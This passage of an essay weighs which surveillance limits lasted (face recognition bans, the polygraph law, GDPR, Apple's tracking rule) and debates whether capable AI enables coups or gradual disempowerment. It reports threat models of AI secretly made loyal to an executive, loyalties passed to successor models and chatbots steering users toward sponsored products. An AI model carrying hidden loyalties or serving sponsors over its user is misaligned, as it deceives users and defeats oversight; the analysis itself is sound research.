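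Profit explains little about why officials reversed the bans. Vendors lobbied, but the officials mostly cited crime, and the demand for the tool came from the police. San Diego's streetlight cameras returned in a similar way.

Police also got around bans that were still in force. *The Washington Post* found in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run face searches for them at least five times, without getting a match. Police in Austin, Texas, had received results from 13 such searches. These are small numbers for large cities. The bans probably still prevented many searches, though nobody has measured how many.

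An Illinois law has had clearer effects on companies. Since 2008 it has required private companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face data, and it lets individuals sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. In November 2021 it shut down its system for recognizing people in users' photos and deleted the face data of more than a billion people, citing public concern and uncertain regulation. In 2025 Amazon added a feature to its Ring doorbells that recognizes familiar faces, but biometric laws kept the company from offering it in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon.

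Businesses have fought the Illinois law in court and in the legislature. In 2024 the state kept the consent requirement but limited damages, so an employee who scans a fingerprint every day can claim for one violation instead of hundreds.

### The ban on lie detectors at work

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 shows that a ban on a popular form of surveillance can last. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions. In the 1980s American employers gave perhaps two million tests a year, many of them to people applying for jobs at shops and banks who were not suspected of anything. The law prohibits most private employers from requiring or requesting a test. It exempts government employers and makes exceptions for security firms, companies that handle controlled drugs and some theft investigations.

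The law ended most polygraph testing and has lasted 38 years without a major reversal. Employers had less reason to fight it than the number of tests suggests. A 1983 review for Congress had found little scientific evidence that polygraphs could screen job applicants. Employers still wanted to judge applicants' honesty, but they could switch to written honesty tests, which the law doesn't cover.

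The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act can apply to newer technology because it covers the polygraph and any similar device used to give an opinion about a person's honesty. Massachusetts also bans employers from using lie detector tests. In 2023, a job applicant there sued the pharmacy chain CVS over its video interviews, alleging that AI had analyzed applicants' faces and voices to judge their integrity. A federal judge let the case go ahead in 2024, and CVS settled.

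### Measured effects of privacy rules

Researchers have measured the effects of privacy rules better than those of AI bans. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Using records from a large cloud computing company, Mert Demirer and colleagues found that European firms afterwards stored 26 percent less data than comparable American firms and did 15 percent less processing. These are large differences, but they cover all kinds of data, not only data used for surveillance.

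The effect on advertising was smaller. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a company that tracks visitors to travel websites and found that the number of people it could observe fell by about 12.5 percent. The remaining people were easier to follow for long periods and worth more to advertisers, which made up for part of the loss. A likely reason is that privacy-minded users, who used to delete their cookies and so each looked like several people, now refused tracking.

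Some effects also faded or hurt competition. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors, many of which collect data, by 15 percent just after the GDPR took effect. Google's share grew relative to smaller vendors, and by the end of 2018 the number of vendors that websites used had recovered. A study of Google's app store found that about a third of apps disappeared after the law took effect and that launches of new ones fell by half. Some of those apps may have been worthless or intrusive, but the researchers concluded that users lost useful products too.

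In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Most people refused. Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022 as a result, roughly 8 percent of the previous year's total. But its advertising revenue in 2025 was about 70 percent higher than in 2021. Apple's limit had made better prediction more valuable, and Meta had rebuilt its systems to predict people's responses from less outside data, an improvement it credits largely to AI.

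Tracking proved hard to remove. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change. The apps lost access to Apple's advertising identifier but contained about as much tracking software as before, and a few used other signals to recognize devices. The change may still have protected people from fraud. Bo Bian, Michaela Pagel and Huan Tang found that complaints of financial fraud fell in American neighborhoods with more iPhone users, relative to those with fewer. iPhone owners differ from other people in many ways, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

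Apple's rule is a voluntary limit that has lasted, and most of its cost fell on Apple's rivals. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 for imposing the rule in a way that unfairly burdened other companies. Google planned a similar step that would have affected its own business. In 2020 it promised to remove tracking cookies from Chrome within two years, but it repeatedly postponed the change and then abandoned it. Besides the financial obstacle, Google faced concern from British regulators, who feared that removing the cookies would strengthen it against smaller advertising companies.

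### Which limits lasted

| Limit | Outcome | Who paid for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's weapons and surveillance pledge, 2018 | Removed in 2025 | Google |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | Narrowed in 2024 | OpenAI |
| Amazon's pause on police face recognition, 2020 | No known reversal | Amazon, but very little |
| Anthropic's two military limits | Kept, with exclusion from defense work | Anthropic |
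| Google's plan to remove tracking cookies, 2020 | Abandoned | Google and other ad sellers |
| Apple's tracking rule, 2021 | Kept | Mostly other companies |
| City and state bans on police face recognition, from 2019 | Some kept, some reversed | Police |
| Illinois biometric law, 2008 | Kept, with lower damages | Companies that collect face data or fingerprints |
| Lie detector law, 1988 | Kept | Employers, who had alternatives |
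| European AI bans, 2025 | In force, too new to judge | Sellers, users and police |

Voluntary limits mostly lasted when they cost the company that set them little money. Anthropic is the exception, but the limits it kept have faced a serious challenge for only about a year, and it gave up many others. Binding limits lasted better, even when they cost money. The Illinois law and the lie detector law both let the people affected sue, so enforcement doesn't depend on a company's goodwill or a regulator's priorities. Both laws also prohibit specific acts that a court can recognize, such as scanning a face without consent, while terms like "mass surveillance" and "significant harm" are much more open to dispute.

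Among the laws covered here, the most durable restrict private companies and leave government largely free. The lie detector law exempts government employers, the Illinois law exempts public agencies, and the AI Act leaves out national security. The city bans on face recognition did restrict government, but several were gone within three years. These examples are famous pledges and controversial laws, so they are not a fair sample of all limits.

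## Arguments about whether more capable AI will follow the same pattern

All the evidence so far comes from AI that depends on people. Police officers have to act on a facial recognition match, and human workers still keep companies and governments running. Two papers from 2025 argue that more capable AI could end this dependence, which would strengthen the incentive to use it for surveillance, manipulation and war. Other researchers expect the incentive to weaken, because AI that can do almost any job will have more profitable uses and because people and institutions can resist.

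### Repression without willing people

Repression has always required many informers, censors, jailers and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on such people, and that soldiers have often refused to help with coups. AI could take over these people's work. This may have begun on a small scale in China, where police forces that acquired face recognition later hired fewer officers.

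Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. An AI company's chief executive could secretly make its models loyal to the executive, and those models could build the same loyalty into later ones, including some that eventually control military robots. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy and hack into other people's systems.

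They also estimate how large an AI workforce could be. By 2030, the largest AI company may have enough computing power for 10²³ operations per second, while estimates for a human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between a million and 10 billion artificial workers, each working almost five times as many hours a year as a person. The world has about 20 million full-time researchers. Even at the lowest estimate, it would be unprecedented for one person to control a million tireless experts.

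The argument has demanding premises. AI must surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and must control robots that can replace soldiers. Loyal machines become dangerous only once armies and governments rely on them. Someone must also want to seize power, and Davidson and colleagues don't estimate how many people would try. None of this requires surveillance to be profitable.

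Some researchers doubt that AI can replace so many people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even human-level AI does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy". A ruler with an AI army would still depend on whoever trains the models and repairs the machines. The US Defense Department raised a similar concern when it argued that Anthropic might change Claude's behavior during an operation. Davidson and colleagues answer that AI could eventually do the training and repairs as well. Until then, automation would leave the ruler dependent on fewer people, each harder to replace but also easier to watch and reward.

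Human refusal may already be a weaker check than it appears. Sania and colleagues compared six AI systems used for policing, security and welfare, and found that human oversight often fails because the people responsible for it don't exercise it. One of the six is Lavender, which the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Intelligence officers told *+972 Magazine* in 2024 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target before approving an attack. The military replied that such systems only assist analysts, who must verify each target independently. If the officers' account is right, people could still have refused to approve an attack, but they had little time to find a reason to.

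### When governments and companies need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose control of society without a coup. Their argument has four main premises:

- Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and cooperation.
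- AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role, and competitors will displace anyone who refuses to use it.
- Systems that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and votes and purchases will have less influence.
- Economies, governments and cultures won't reliably correct each other, because a company that gains wealth can use it to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did.

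The main historical evidence cited for the claim that governments neglect people they don't need comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that oil and mineral wealth did not generally make countries less democratic, but Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil has hindered transitions to democracy since the 1970s. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. Democracies also serve retired people well although they no longer work, which is another difficulty for the claim. Retired people vote, but they also have savings and working relatives, so their position may not predict what would happen if hardly anyone worked.

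Kulveit and colleagues also expect persuasion to become more powerful. Tailoring an argument to one person used to take another person's time, and AI makes it easy to do for millions of people. AI could also test many messages to find the weaknesses in people's judgment faster than societies learn to defend themselves. At the extreme, they imagine systems that can reliably override human judgment. No experiment has shown anything close to this. Even in the bookshop experiment, where a chatbot openly steered people toward sponsored books, almost four in ten chose something else. Outside an experiment, rival persuaders would also pull people in different directions.

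In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual disempowerment leaves out resistance. He reads Kulveit and colleagues as describing feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down, as if people would not fight back against a catastrophe. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can choose to walk through or not. The dozens of American cities that canceled their contracts for license plate readers are a small example of that choice.

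Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that each remedy can create a new weakness. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on the government, which no longer depends on their taxes. This is a good reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't show that resistance would fail. Jedlička thinks that people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI could themselves cause the worst upheavals.

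### Advertising and wages

The case that the pull will weaken starts with market size, because the world spends far more on human labor than on advertising or armed forces. The research firm WARC forecasts that world advertising spending will reach $1.34 trillion in 2026, as reported in Podnews' *Global advertising spend surges 11.9% to $1.34trn this year despite consumer caution* (2026). Davidson and colleagues put labor spending at about half of the world's economic output, or roughly $50 trillion a year, which is 37 times as much as advertising. World output is now about $120 trillion, so the same share would raise labor income to $60 trillion and the ratio to 45. Armed forces spent about $2.7 trillion in 2024, but military and advertising spending together come to less than a tenth of labor income.

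A company that can sell an artificial worker for almost any task therefore has far more to gain, in principle, from ordinary work than from advertising or war, but AI companies can't collect whole salaries. On the $50 trillion estimate, they would take in $1 trillion a year if AI did a tenth of the world's paid work for a fifth of the usual wage. That is less than advertisers spend now, and AI would have to do more than 13 percent of all work at that price to bring in more. Competition could push the price much lower. AI companies can't collect all advertising money either, because much of it pays for access to an audience.

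Labor income also includes the pay of police officers, prison guards, censors, soldiers and advertising copywriters, so some of the AI sold to replace labor would be used for surveillance or manipulation. The comparison is good evidence that other work offers a larger market, but it doesn't imply that AI companies would refuse to sell AI for surveillance or manipulation.

It also replaces one worry with another, that workers could lose their bargaining power. They can bargain because employers need them, and a strike has little force if AI can do the strikers' jobs. In the United States, labor's share of nonfarm business income fell from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports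 a further fall. On a different measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

AI can't have caused most of this decline. Labor's share of business income has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, so at least two thirds of the fall since 1960 came before chatbots existed. The worldwide decline has been smaller. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) cites International Labour Organization estimates that output per hour grew by 58 percent from 2004 to 2024 and labor income by 53 percent. Labor income is therefore about 3 percent lower than if it had kept pace with output. Still, Kulveit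 and colleagues regard labor's share as one measure of human influence over the economy, and it is moving in the direction they fear. If AI lowered it much further, people could lose much of their power even if the content claim is false.

### Whether an AI agent serves its user

More capable AI could also protect people from manipulation. An AI agent that acts for its user could compare loans, bargain over a phone bill and filter out advertisements. Even a short request for a neutral comparison table made some chatbots nearly stop recommending a sponsor's flight. If many people used such agents, sellers would gain less from hiding high prices or exploiting impatience.

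Whether the agent stays loyal depends partly on who pays its supplier. Suppose a user pays $20 a month for an agent, or $240 a year, and buys $5,000 worth of goods through it. If sellers offer the supplier a 5 percent commission for being chosen, the supplier can earn another $250 and has as much reason to please the sellers as to please the user. Podnews reports that WARC expects advertising money to follow AI assistants as people use them to find and buy products. A user who notices a bad deal can switch suppliers, but Acemoglu and colleagues' models of advertising suggest that the people who most need protection are the least likely to notice.

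Outsiders could test this by giving an agent the same shopping task with and without a sponsor, as researchers did with flights. But even a perfectly loyal agent would protect people mainly as customers. It could help someone appeal a decision by an employer or the police, but it couldn't refuse a workplace monitoring system or a street camera on that person's behalf.

### Slow institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects on society will depend more on human and organizational change than on the technology's abilities. They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They criticize many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, for assuming that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They also criticize people who treat existing institutions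 as fixed and want only to protect them.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They start their analysis from this delay and ask how drug testing could become faster. They see institutions as stabilizing but in need of serious reform. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they favor many defenses against AI risks. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected of these defenses.

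Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. If the same is true of surveillance, societies should have time to write rules before AI replaces whole police forces or armies. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to adopt AI faster, because each fears falling behind its rivals and because a war or other emergency can cut short the usual checks. The Pentagon has already approved AI from several companies for its classified networks, although reorganizing an army around AI is much harder than signing agreements.

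Adding surveillance to an existing system also takes much less organizational change than replacing its staff. Some police departments in Washington State apparently gave the Border Patrol access to their license plate cameras by changing a setting, and the legislature acted only after researchers exposed the searches. Slow institutions therefore protect better against a fully automated state than against drift. They can even make drift easier, because the courts and legislatures that write and enforce limits are often slower than the agencies they oversee.

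### From ordinary incentives to catastrophe

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk catastrophic if it threatens roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. It calls a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, for example under a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Ordinary commercial incentives could contribute to either outcome in several steps.

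| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Companies and consumers pay to develop general-purpose AI | Strong, from usage and revenue figures |
| Governments and employers use it to watch or influence people | Many known cases, but no reliable rate |
| Governments need far fewer willing people | Slight, mainly from police hiring in China |
| Protests, strikes, courts and elections can no longer correct mistakes | Some on protests, almost none on the rest |
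| The people or systems in control keep it indefinitely | None beyond theoretical arguments |

Surveillance and war can do great harm even if they remain a small share of AI revenue, because harm doesn't grow in proportion to revenue. The American atomic bomb project cost less than 1 percent of what the country produced in 1945. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Companies that buy AI for programming and office work also pay most of the cost of developing models that a security service can later use, so a small market for surveillance would offer little protection if the larger market kept making surveillance cheaper.

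A coup would make some of these changes suddenly, while gradual disempowerment would spread them over years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual path in which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a less visible version, in which people could remain comfortable and keep voting while officials relied on AI to draft laws, advise on them and carry them out. Voters could still replace politicians, but doing so would have less and less effect.

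Losing the power to correct mistakes would matter more than any single abuse. San Diego's mayor switched off the streetlight cameras after public opposition, and Singapore's parliament limited police use of contact-tracing data after an outcry, because both governments had to care what people thought. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy military AI from several independent companies, so that no single supplier can build hidden loyalties into all of it. Using several suppliers would do little to restrain a government if they had all accepted the same broad terms of use.

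The last step, permanent control, has the least evidence. Every past dictatorship has depended on many people and faced the eventual death of its leader, so there is no example of a regime without these limits. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems could preserve a ruler's goals far into the future, but no AI system has yet kept the same goals through decades of upgrades. They also acknowledge that if a coup captured only one country, other countries might stop its leaders from ruling forever. Gradual disempowerment could become permanent only if most of the powerful countries drifted the same way. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to cause this, while Jedlička expects countries to diverge.

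But control could be catastrophic without being permanent. If AI kept a repressive government in power for an extra 30 years, that could harm hundreds of millions of people even if the government eventually fell.
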